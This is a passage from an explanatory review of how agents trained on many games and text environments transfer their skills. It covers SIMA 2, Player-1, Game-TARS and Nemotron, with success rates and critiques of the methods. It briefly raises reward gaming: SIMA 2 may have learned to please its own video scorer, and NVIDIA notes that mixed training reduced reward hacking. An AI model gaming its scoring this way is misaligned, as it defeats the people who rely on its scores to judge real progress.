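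The same key can still do different things in different games, and the same mouse movement can turn the view by different amounts. ByteDance therefore swapped keys at random during training and explained the new controls in the prompt, for instance that X now moved the player forward. It also rescaled the mouse movements, so the agent had to use the effects of its earlier movements to work out how far to move the mouse.

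A model can have access to a game's controls and still play badly. Google DeepMind tested its ordinary Gemini models in ten game environments for *SIMA 2* (2025). Even after considerable work on the prompts, the small Flash-Lite model succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and the larger Pro model in 7.0%.

### Copying thousands of hours of play

Game-TARS learns mainly by behaviour cloning. ByteDance started from a model that handles both images and text, then trained it on over 500 billion tokens, including more than 20,000 hours of gameplay. Some players thought aloud as they played, which gave the agent examples of reasoning to go with the actions.

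In long recordings, the player continues the previous action in over 90% of steps, so a network trained by cloning can predict most actions correctly by repeating the last one. To discourage this, ByteDance halved the weight of each successive repeat in the training loss, to ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The agent's overall accuracy in predicting players' actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on changes of action rose from 12% to 39%, and its success rate in combat tasks rose from 15% to 22%.

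ByteDance tested the agent on four browser games that were new to it and compared it with people who had never played them. The agent beat the people in two of the games. The comparison used the agent's best result from at least five runs and the best result among at least four people, so it shows how well the agent can play but not how reliably. The games also paused while the agent computed its next action. In ViZDoom, a set of levels based on the shooter Doom, the agent outscored GPT-5 and other leading general-purpose models of 2025. ViZDoom was new to the agent, but it had trained on many other shooters.

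In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper source of recordings. Some players post videos with a small picture of a gamepad in the corner that lights up as they press buttons. The researchers trained an image model to read these pictures, and it was 96% accurate for buttons and somewhat less precise for joysticks. This gave them 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games, though 15 games with over 1,000 hours each make up more than a third of the total.

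The resulting agent, NitroGen, has 500 million parameters. It looks at a single frame and produces the next 16 gamepad actions. It takes no instructions and cannot plan far ahead.

NitroGen's best-known result, an improvement of up to 52% in a game left out of its initial training, came after further training on that game, so it does not measure zero-shot play. Magne and colleagues trained the agent on 30 hours of recordings from the new game, a 3D action game, and compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings. The earlier training improved the completion rate in combat tasks by 52% in relative terms, which would turn a rate of 40% into 61%. The gain was 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game, so NitroGen had mostly learned how to fight and move around from the other games.

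Magne and colleagues also tested NitroGen without this further training, and it completed a range of tasks in 2D and 3D games. It did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones, which suggests that it had not just memorised levels. But this version had trained on the whole dataset, which may have included the tested games.

### Teaching a language model to act

SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, which has extensive knowledge of games but can barely play them. Google DeepMind trained it on recordings of people playing, mixed with ordinary Gemini training data to preserve its other abilities. Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue for a smaller set of recordings. Google DeepMind then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

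In its ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the 2024 SIMA agent and nearly as often as experienced human players. The human players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better when there was no limit. SIMA 2 was weakest at gathering resources and at combat.

Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, both of which were left out of its gameplay training. It beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft, it completed 26 of 50 kinds of task at least once, compared with two for the earlier agent.

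On subsets of these tasks, people new to the games succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. *SIMA 2* describes the agent's performance as approaching theirs. However, the researchers counted only people's first attempts, because a person learns a game's mechanics within two or three tasks. The comparison therefore leaves out fast learning, which is probably people's largest advantage.

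SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. In ASKA, SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced players.

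The scores came from the same model that supplied the rewards, so the agent may partly have learned to produce videos that this model rates highly. A separate test gives better evidence of real improvement. Researchers guided the agent through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings, and after practice it got much further than before, building a shelter within an hour. In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. After this practice, its scores also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, though these tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things.

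### Player-1: practice in sixteen small games

Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, which makes it hard to reward an agent automatically. In late 2026, Ouyang and colleagues avoided this problem by building sixteen simple games of their own. Five involve combat, four driving, four navigation, two aiming and one a crafting menu. Each game detects when the agent hits a target or reaches a checkpoint, so it can compute the reward exactly, but the agent sees only the screen. Defeating an enemy typically earns 1 point and crafting an item 3, while taking damage subtracts half a point in some of the combat games.

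To keep the agent from learning the quirks of these games, the researchers randomised their colours, camera positions, layouts and control sensitivity.

Player-1 has two versions, which started from Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. Both first learned to imitate recordings of 172 games, 16.4 hours in all. Each then trained with PPO for 200 rounds. Every round had 16 episodes of each game, with at most 50 decisions per episode.

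Because the games pay on different scales, Ouyang and colleagues normalised each action's *advantage*, how much better it turned out than predicted, within each game:

normalised advantage = (advantage − game's mean advantage) / game's standard deviation

Suppose the mean is zero in both the crafting game and a driving game, and the standard deviations are 3 and 0.5. An action that turned out 3 points better than predicted in the crafting game then gets a value of 1, and so does one that turned out half a point better in the driving game. This balances only the policy's updates, and the value network still has to predict the original rewards.

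### What carried over to Minecraft

Practising the sixteen games greatly improved Player-1's results in Minecraft, which is not one of them. The table gives success rates on 200 combat tasks and 100 harvesting tasks. GameScaling, the strongest of the other agents compared, learned from recordings of many games.

| Model | Combat (%) | Harvesting (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 11.8 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
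| Player-1, 9 billion, after recordings | 12.5 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| Player-1, 9 billion, after practice | 52.3 | 10.4 | 38.3 |
| Player-1, 35 billion, after recordings | 30.3 | 9.5 | 23.4 |
| Player-1, 35 billion, after practice | 55.6 | 12.0 | 41.0 |
| GameScaling, 27 billion | 28.0 | 13.9 | 23.3 |

Combat accounts for about 95% of the improvement from practice in both versions of Player-1. In the smaller version, combat success rose by 40 percentage points and harvesting success by 4. Both versions did worse than GameScaling at harvesting.

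This looks much more like the transfer of practised control skills than a general ability to play new games. In a typical combat task, the agent is given a sword and armour and must kill a particular animal or monster. It has to find the target, keep it in view and strike, which it practised in the aiming and combat games. Harvesting can also require knowledge of Minecraft, such as which tool is needed to mine stone, and only one of the practice games involved crafting. The time limit may also be partly to blame, because each attempt lasted at most 1,000 decisions of 50 milliseconds, or 50 seconds of game time, which is short for a task with several steps.

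Even practised skills did not always transfer. In ViZDoom, practice raised the smaller version's scaled score from 0.44 to 1.08 for precise shooting and from 0.18 to 0.60 for navigation. But on maps that require moving and fighting at once, its score fell from 0.53 to 0.30, below the original Qwen model's 0.43. One of the practice games, a 3D arena, also requires doing both at once. The larger version improved slightly on those maps but got a little worse at navigation.

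The widest test was GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, so any general ability to handle new games gained from practice should have been most visible there. Practice raised the smaller version's success rate from 13.1% to 15.9%, or 14 more successes in 510 attempts, a difference small enough to be chance.

### More games, or more relevant ones?

Ouyang and colleagues also varied the number of practice games while keeping total practice at 25,600 episodes. On 100 of the Minecraft tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 17.7% of the time before practice, 39.3% after practising two games, and 51.7% after practising all sixteen. Success rose with each increase in the number of games. They conclude that the variety of games, and not just the amount of practice, drives transfer.

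However, training on just two games, a 2D shooter and 3D navigation, produced nearly two thirds of the gain. The larger sets added 3D aiming, then a 3D sword duel, and finally several more kinds of 3D combat. These additions made the sets more varied, but they also resemble Minecraft combat more closely than the first two games do. The improvement may therefore have come from more relevant practice rather than from more variety. Training on a set of sixteen driving, jumping and menu games would help to separate the two explanations.

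The recordings directly raised the smaller model's Minecraft success by only about one percentage point, but they mattered more for the practice that followed. When the researchers skipped them and went straight to practice, success on the 100 tasks levelled off at 16.7%. The recordings probably taught the model how to use the controls, including how to combine several inputs at once. During practice, the share of turns with combined inputs rose from 65% to 93%, although the model was not directly rewarded for combining inputs.

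### What the models forgot

Training a general-purpose model on games could damage its other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this with 13 tests of mathematics, science, logic, programming, and image and video understanding. Player-1's average scores on the text and image tests stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the original models'. Its programming scores rose by 3 points in the smaller version and 6 in the larger, but that test has only 175 questions, so these gains are five and ten more correct answers.

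Other agents lost more. A 9-billion-parameter version of GameScaling fell by about 45 percentage points on the text tests. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model in programming, 15% lower in competition mathematics and 20% lower in science. *SIMA 2* calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the drop in science.

Player-1's training was short and used low learning rates, both of which limit how far the weights can move. Its better retention therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless in general.

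### Were the new games really new?

A game left out of one stage of training may still appear in another. This matters particularly for Minecraft, because all three of the agents built on language models are tested on it.

| Agent and test | Gameplay of the tested game in training | Other likely sources of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2, ASKA | None before the first test | Probably little, since the game came out in June 2024 |
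| SIMA 2, Minecraft | None | Extensive knowledge from Gemini's pretraining |
| Game-TARS, Minecraft | A large amount | Pretraining of the original model |
| Game-TARS, browser games and ViZDoom | None, according to ByteDance | Many games of similar kinds |
| NitroGen, game left out of pretraining | 30 hours before the test | Many games of similar kinds |
| NitroGen, no further training | Possibly some | Many games of similar kinds |
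| Player-1, Minecraft | Recordings, but no practice | Pretraining of the original model |

Player-1's recordings include some from VPT, an earlier project that collected Minecraft gameplay. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe Minecraft as held out from reinforcement learning, not from all training. The gain from practice is still real, because none of the practice took place in Minecraft. But the agent had already seen how people play the game before it began practising, and it's unclear how much the later gain depended on that. The larger version's success tripled, from 7.8% to 23.4%, after it had trained on the recordings alone. Repeating the experiment without the Minecraft recordings would show how much they contributed.

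The researchers also used 100 of the 300 Minecraft tasks to monitor training and compare designs. The agent did not train on these tasks, but choices that happened to suit them could have somewhat inflated the final result.

Their demonstration of Player-1 in *Watch Dogs 2* comes closer to a test on a new game. The agent walked through a city, got into a car and drove away. Neither the recordings nor the practice set included this game, but the recordings did include *Grand Theft Auto V*, which also involves walking and driving around a city.

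If the aim is a useful agent, it is fair for the agent to use knowledge from pretraining. Google DeepMind chose Minecraft partly to test whether SIMA 2 could use Gemini's knowledge of the game. But such a test can't show that an agent can work out unfamiliar rules. ASKA is a better test of that, though it shares much with the survival games that SIMA 2 trained on. By the grades of novelty used for control agents, most of these games have new layouts, goals and visuals but few new rules.

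### General-purpose models on newly made games

Researchers can avoid most of this contamination by creating new games. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to write 100 minigames, drawing on existing puzzles, videos and research. In one, the player types a code on an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating. Each game comes with a program that solves it using the hidden game state, which proves the game can be solved. The researchers then tested general-purpose models at the highest difficulty, giving them only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

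GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games in real time. It passed 57% when the researchers slowed the games by a factor of 64, and 75% when they paused the games while it chose an action. Its main problem was therefore speed, since it often needs more than ten seconds to choose an action. More reasoning raised its real-time pass rate only from 8% to 9%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% in real time, and Qwen3.5-9B, the model behind the smaller Player-1, passed none.

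The 75% result shows that a current model can handle many games it has never seen if it has time to think, even without training on recorded play for this purpose. But the minigames are short and use familiar ideas, and GPT-6 Astra may have had some advantage in games it had written itself.

When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, its real-time pass rate rose to 31%. For the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that found the moving keys in the image and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, in effect building a fast specialist for that game. Google DeepMind combined fast and slow systems differently, by having Gemini Pro send occasional instructions to SIMA 2, which handled the controls.

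Speed is also a problem in well-known games. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested models on 36 tasks in the battle game *League of Legends*, with about ten seconds of play between decisions. GPT-6 Astra completed 25% of the tasks, and no model did better with high reasoning effort than with low. In the online part of *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of big-budget games, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 20 multi-step Minecraft tasks.

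These results can't be ranked against Player-1's, because the tasks and time limits differ. Ouyang and colleagues mostly left commercial models out of their comparison, estimating that one full evaluation of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $110,000. Their Minecraft tests also paused the game for each decision, so Player-1's 38% doesn't show how well it would play if the game kept running. Testing Player-1 on the minigames, both live and paused, would show whether its practice helps with unfamiliar games and whether a small model is fast enough to benefit.

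Current models can also improve at a new game by keeping notes. In *PlayCraft*, Cheng (2026) had GPT-6.1 models play ten browser games, five classics such as Snake and five newly generated. Each model made ten one-minute attempts at each game and wrote down lessons after every attempt. The game paused while the model was thinking. Scores rose by an average of 11 to 18 points between the first three attempts and the last three, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. A score of 100 is the best that any of the models reached in that game.

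The average gain was about 17 points in the new games and 11 in the classics. Nearly all of the difference comes from one new game, in which a robotic arm moves cans. In the other four new games, the models improved about as much as they did in the classics, so the difference is weak evidence that the models already knew the classics and had less to learn.

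## Does training language-model agents in many environments help them in others?

Unlike a control agent such as Newt, a language-model agent is pretrained on text about shops, kitchens and databases, so it can usually interpret a new instruction without further training. Its tasks also share an interface, because observations, reasoning and actions are all text. Reinforcement learning then mainly adjusts abilities that the model already has in some form. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. Before they trained it in any of these environments, it completed between 27% and 67% of the tasks in each.

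Because of this head start, a language model may already be moderately good at a new task, and training on other tasks can lower its score. A control agent usually scores near zero on a task it has never practised, so earlier training on other tasks can hardly make it worse.

An agent may handle new tasks in a familiar environment, such as new requests in a simulated shop, but still fail in a new environment, such as a simulated kitchen.

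### One training step across many environments

Most of the studies below use GRPO, the method that did well in MTBench by removing the critic. A training step across several environments goes like this:

1. The training software draws a batch of tasks from all the environments.
2. The model attempts each task several times, with a fresh copy of the environment for each attempt.
3. A program, or a second language model with a list of criteria, scores each finished attempt.
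4. The algorithm compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same task.
5. A single gradient step makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model tries eight times to find a kettle in a simulated house and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If another environment gives 10 points for success, two successes in eight produce the same advantages. Differences in reward scale cancel out, but Wu and colleagues found that some tasks can still have much larger gradients than others.

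Unlike Player-1's training method, GRPO has no value network to evaluate each action separately, so every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. It therefore penalizes a good search early in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that caused the failure.

With GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, eight attempts will all fail about two-thirds of the time.

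*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open-weight model, describes training steps that each used 256 prompts from 21 environments, with 16 responses per prompt, for a total of 4,096 responses. If the environments had equal shares, each would supply about 12 prompts per step.

### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

Xi and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a request. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts Minecraft items from recipes, and in ALFWorld, it does household chores. BabyAI is the grid world that Gato also learned.

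Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised that model's success on hard ones from 17% to 78%. Transfer was much weaker in SearchQA, where success on hard questions rose from 10% to 21%. They recommend training on easy tasks first and hard tasks second. This order gave the best overall score in five of their ten comparisons, so it is a reasonable default, though it doesn't reliably improve results.

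They then trained the model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The table gives the 7B model's success rates, with the training environment in bold.

| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
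| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

On average, training raised success by 41 percentage points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the other four. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively.

Most of the transfer was to BabyAI, where training in other environments raised the 7B model's success by about 11 points on average. Such training left its success in SearchQA almost unchanged and slightly lowered it in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easier to transfer to because they require less background knowledge. ALFWorld is harder partly because the response to every invalid command is "Nothing happens", with no indication of what went wrong.

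Training in SearchQA raised success in WebShop by 18 points. The untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search bar, whereas the trained one searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI, however, cut success in WebShop by almost two thirds. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list, which the other environments don't provide.

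### Does adding a second environment help?

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. The model usually kept what it had learned in the first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score fell by only 0.2 points. Training in all five environments in sequence gave about the same results as training on a random mixture of them, though the model sometimes forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA along the way.

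These results show that one model can learn five environments without much interference. The model trained on all five, so the results don't show whether that training would help it in a new environment.

Training in two environments does leave three for testing, and the results there depended on which two the model practised in and in what order. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered success in WebShop from 38% to 23%. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave results 16 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order. A second environment can therefore undo the benefit of the first, so training in more environments doesn't guarantee transfer.

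### What makes a good training environment?

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of an environment that predict how training in it affects performance elsewhere. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target).

The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, even after much reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then ran reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. They compare the supervised stage to *mid-training*, which comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

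Success rates fell in all twelve tests outside the training environment. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, along with the two properties Liu and colleagues consider important. They use the amount of text per observation to measure how much information the agent has to process, and the average length of an attempt, with failures counted as 50 steps, to measure how much planning the task needs.

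| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Change in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training on SciWorld or Sokoban, which combine long observations with long attempts, reduced performance in other environments the least. Realism was a poor predictor of transfer. A model trained on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did better in SciWorld than one trained on ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar actions with household and laboratory objects.

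To test whether training on ALFWorld hurt performance elsewhere the most only because the model learned the most from it, the researchers trained longer on Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68 points. The average loss in other environments grew to 4.7 points, still less than with ALFWorld.

Four environments are too few to establish two predictors, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Attempts in ALFWorld were only 1.5 steps shorter than in SciWorld, so planning can't explain much of the difference between the two. And because failed attempts count as 50 steps, the planning measure partly reflects how poorly the model already did in each environment.

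### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues therefore added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training attempts. They kept the task, the available actions and the reward the same.

With the added text, success outside the training environment improved in seven of nine tests, stayed level in one and fell very slightly in one. The largest gain was in ALFWorld after WebShop training, where the model succeeded in 25.8% of tasks with the added text and 17.0% without it. Its success rate before WebShop training was between those two figures, so the training improved its ALFWorld performance only when the text was added. In separate runs without the supervised stage, the added text raised scores in ALFWorld and WebShop but lowered them in Sokoban.

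This is good evidence that distracting text can help an agent transfer, but weaker evidence that information-rich observations explain the improvement. If they did, ALFWorld should have benefited most, because its observations were the shortest, and WebShop should have gained little, but the opposite happened. The distractions may instead work mainly by making it harder for the model to rely on the exact wording of one environment.

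### Mid-training and reasoning

To see what the supervised stage contributed, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning on a model that had skipped it and had practiced only briefly in WebShop. The supervised stage helped the model keep its skill in the environments it covered. After practice in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 38% to 34% with the supervised stage and from 34% to 15% without it.

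The pattern reversed in Sokoban, which was not part of the supervised data. After practice in WebShop, the model with the supervised stage fell from 14% to 9% in Sokoban, while the model without it stayed at about 13%. A developer who doesn't know where customers will use an agent therefore has reason to make the supervised data as broad as possible.

Liu and colleagues also had the model produce each action directly, without step-by-step reasoning. This made little difference in some of the training environments. Without the supervised stage, a model trained in ALFWorld even did slightly better there when it didn't reason, at 77% against 73%. But elsewhere, success rates often fell sharply without reasoning. With the supervised stage, a model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned and 1.0% when it didn't.

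They conclude that reasoning keeps a model from learning shortcuts that work in only one environment. However, they turned reasoning off during both training and testing, so some of the loss may have come from the lack of reasoning during the test, which could hurt an untrained model too. Training without reasoning and then testing with it would help separate these effects.

Xi and colleagues found that training an agent in one environment usually improved its performance in others, while Liu and colleagues found that it usually hurt. The two studies used different models and settings, and their results differ even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised WebShop success by 6 points in the first study and lowered it by 8 in the second. Together, the results suggest that training in a single environment has a small and unpredictable effect on performance in others, but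 a large positive effect on new tasks in the same environment.

### Four kinds of exercise instead of one

Neither study kept the amount of training fixed while varying the number of environments. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, did this for programming exercises. They used four environments, which a simple function, f(x) = 2x + 3, can illustrate:

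- *Induction*: given that 1 produces 5 and 2 produces 7, write the function.
- *Deduction*: given the function and the input 4, predict the output, 11.
- *Abduction*: given the function and the output 13, find an input that produces it, 5.
- *Fuzzing*: given the function and a test, such as that the result must be positive, find an input that breaks it. Here −2 would do.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 induction exercises and another on 5,000 exercises of each kind, all written by a larger language model. The second copy did better on mathematics tests, which neither had practised. On new programming problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Training on induction alone also made the model better at easy programming problems but worse at medium ones, a problem the second copy avoided.

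They saw the same pattern when they compared the four-way mixture with 25,000 real programming-contest problems. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, also scored higher in mathematics and on the ten-attempt programming measure when trained on the mixture than when trained on the real problems. The comparison with real problems is harder to interpret because the two sets differ in origin as well as variety. But more real problems would probably not have closed the gap, since Qwen3-8B stopped improving early whether it trained on 25,000 of them or 81,000.

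The comparison between one and four kinds of exercise is the cleanest evidence in favour of variety, because the total number of exercises was the same in both cases. But each exercise needs only one answer, while an agent in WebShop has to act, read the result and change its plan. This experiment can't show whether variety helps with that.

*CrossEnv* (2026) comes closer to agents' normal work. It starts from one supervised model and compares reinforcement learning on tasks within a single environment with reinforcement learning on tasks that require several. The cross-environment training gave better results on three outside benchmarks. The agents became better at using the output of one tool in a later step and at finishing long tasks. On one of the benchmarks, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the final agent only matched the original model, because the supervised stage had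 lowered the score and reinforcement learning recovered the loss.

### Corecraft: one realistic company

A single well-made environment may be more useful than several simple ones. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated computer-parts retailer in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. The agent uses 23 tools to work with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and warranties. Some details are deliberately awkward. For example, a search returns at most ten orders without warning that there are more.

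Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each. A second language model checks the agent's answer against the list, and the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets. An answer that meets three of four criteria gets a reward of 0.75 in training, but the agent passes the task only if its answer meets all four.

GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks from the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

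They also tested it on benchmarks from other groups. Success in the retail part of τ²-bench rose from 68.7% to 76.1%, though this is also customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is a stronger test of transfer because its 108 tasks use 32 applications and include grading coursework and managing servers. Success on Toolathlon rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The model also became more reliable, completing 19 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10.

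Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which builds such environments, and they attribute the transfer to the environment's quality, diversity and realism. Their experiment can't establish this because they didn't train the same model in a cruder version of the company, a comparison they propose as future work. The gain may come partly from general habits, such as making more tool calls before giving up, that the model could also learn in a simpler environment.

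*EnvOpt* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a single training set for three benchmarks. An AI agent kept revising the training set in response to the model's results. The table compares the percentage-point changes in these studies.

| Study | Trained on | New tasks in the training environments | Other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 7B model | one environment at a time | +41 on average | +3 on average |
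| Liu and colleagues, with supervised stage | one environment at a time | +36 on average | −4 on average |
| Mehta and colleagues | one company | +11 | +2 to +7 |
| *EnvOpt* | a set for three benchmarks | +4 to +11 | +1 to +6 |

The models and tests differ too much to rank the training methods. But in every row, the model improved more on new tasks in familiar environments than on tasks in new environments, so a high score on held-out tasks from familiar environments is weak evidence of how an agent will perform with unfamiliar tools.

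### Generating environments automatically

Experts can't write thousands of companies by hand. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one language-model agent, the synthesizer, creates tasks and another, the solver, tries them. The synthesizer works in five stages:

1. It picks a new subject, such as a day spa, and designs a database and a set of tools. The spa's tools list services, list therapists and book appointments.
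2. It writes a simple request, a correct solution and a program that checks the database afterwards. The check must fail before the solution runs and pass after it.
3. The solver attempts the task 20 times. The synthesizer revises the task unless the solver succeeds at least 80% of the time.
4. The synthesizer makes the task harder in four further steps, by adding conditions, records or irrelevant tools. Each version has a target range for the solver's success rate, from 60–80% down to 0–20%.
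5. A final check makes sure that the five versions use at least five different ways of raising the difficulty.

In the hardest spa task, a pregnant customer asks for several treatments within a budget, including a massage with soft pressure. The database contains a "Prenatal Massage" that sounds ideal but has medium pressure. GLM-5.1, a stronger model than the solver, completed this task only 22% of the time. It usually failed because it booked the prenatal massage without heeding the pressure listed in the database.

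The system produced 4,504 tasks on 1,040 subjects, with more than 8,000 different tools. As with Kulak's 3,000 environments, these counts overstate the variety of skills, because every task, whatever its subject, involves reading and changing a database through short function calls. The automatic check shows that at least one solution passes, but it doesn't prove that a task is sound, since a checking program that overlooks a condition in the request would also reward wrong solutions.

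The published training results do not settle whether training in many environments helps agents in others. Reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average reward from 30% to about 70%, but only on tasks it was training on. Prime Intellect found transfer to outside benchmarks when it trained a different model to imitate GLM-5.1's attempts. That model's score on a test of function calling rose from 18.9% to 52.3%. However, it had not previously been trained as an assistant, so it may mostly have learned the basic format of a tool call. The tasks may also be too easy for current models, since GLM-5.1 already solved 79% of the hardest ones on average.

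### What developers do

Developers of open-weight models train on wide mixtures, but they disagree about whether to train on everything at once.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable than training on them in separate stages, and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. The 21 environments of Nemotron 3 Super cover mathematics, programming, science, safety, chat, long documents, puzzles and tool use. NVIDIA found that training in a single environment severely worsened results on other benchmarks, although it gives no figures. It still moved full software-engineering tasks to a later stage, because they take much longer to run and would have delayed the others.

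*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a joint training stage that also includes office work, search and command-line use. NVIDIA varied the software that connects the model to its tools so that the model wouldn't depend on one format. Xi and colleagues saw this kind of problem with BabyAI's list of actions.

For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek entirely replaced its earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. It first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks, then trained one model to reproduce the outputs of more than ten of them. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the loss of performance that mixed training often causes.

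*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also reports that training on reasoning and agent tasks together can cause conflicts. Its developers trained just two specialists, one for reasoning and one for agent tasks, because preliminary tests suggested that many narrower ones would take a lot of resources and add little. By October, NVIDIA had combined the approaches. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained the Super model with broad reinforcement learning, then trained specialists in video, visual tool use and alignment and merged their abilities into one network.

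NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's findings are compatible. A model that trains in one environment after another, or in only one, can lose other skills. Training on a mixture of environments prevents this because the model keeps practising every skill. Training separate specialists also protects the final model, since each specialist can lose the skills that the others cover without harming it. To find out which approach is better, a developer would have to try both with the same amount of computation and the same tasks.

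These reports count environments differently, so their totals aren't comparable. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) mentions about 120,000 environments for training a programming agent, while NVIDIA reports 21. Each of NVIDIA's 21 is a broad type of task with many examples, so MiMo's training wasn't necessarily thousands of times more varied.

### How much is due to reinforcement learning?

A current general-purpose model can write software, search the web, solve mathematical problems, handle a customer's complaint and do many other tasks with one set of weights. In this sense a generalist agent already exists, and it has a wider repertoire than any of the control agents.

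Pretraining supplies most of the model's knowledge, and supervised training teaches it how to use tools, so this breadth may not come from multitask reinforcement learning. To show that reinforcement learning is responsible, an experiment has to start from a fixed model and change only the training that follows.

Xi and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons meet this standard and show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's skill in an environment. Their runs on the five-environment mixture show that it can do so in several environments at once. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is some evidence that more supervised training would not have done as well, since its reinforcement learning across many environments matched or beat a heavily fine-tuned supervised model in every domain that NVIDIA tested. MiMo's developers found that reinforcement learning for programming agents also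 improved results in mathematics and general reasoning, so some of the gains spread beyond the practised tasks.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having more environments. Sancaktar and colleagues' comparison of one and four kinds of exercise does, but only for short exercises and for models with about 8 billion parameters. To test the effect directly in agents, researchers could train copies of one model in one, five or twenty environments, with the same total number of attempts for each copy, and test them in environments that no stage of training had included. They would probably have to create the test environments specially, as researchers did with games, and make them differ from the training environments in more than their subject.

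## Should a generalist be one network or a collection of specialists?

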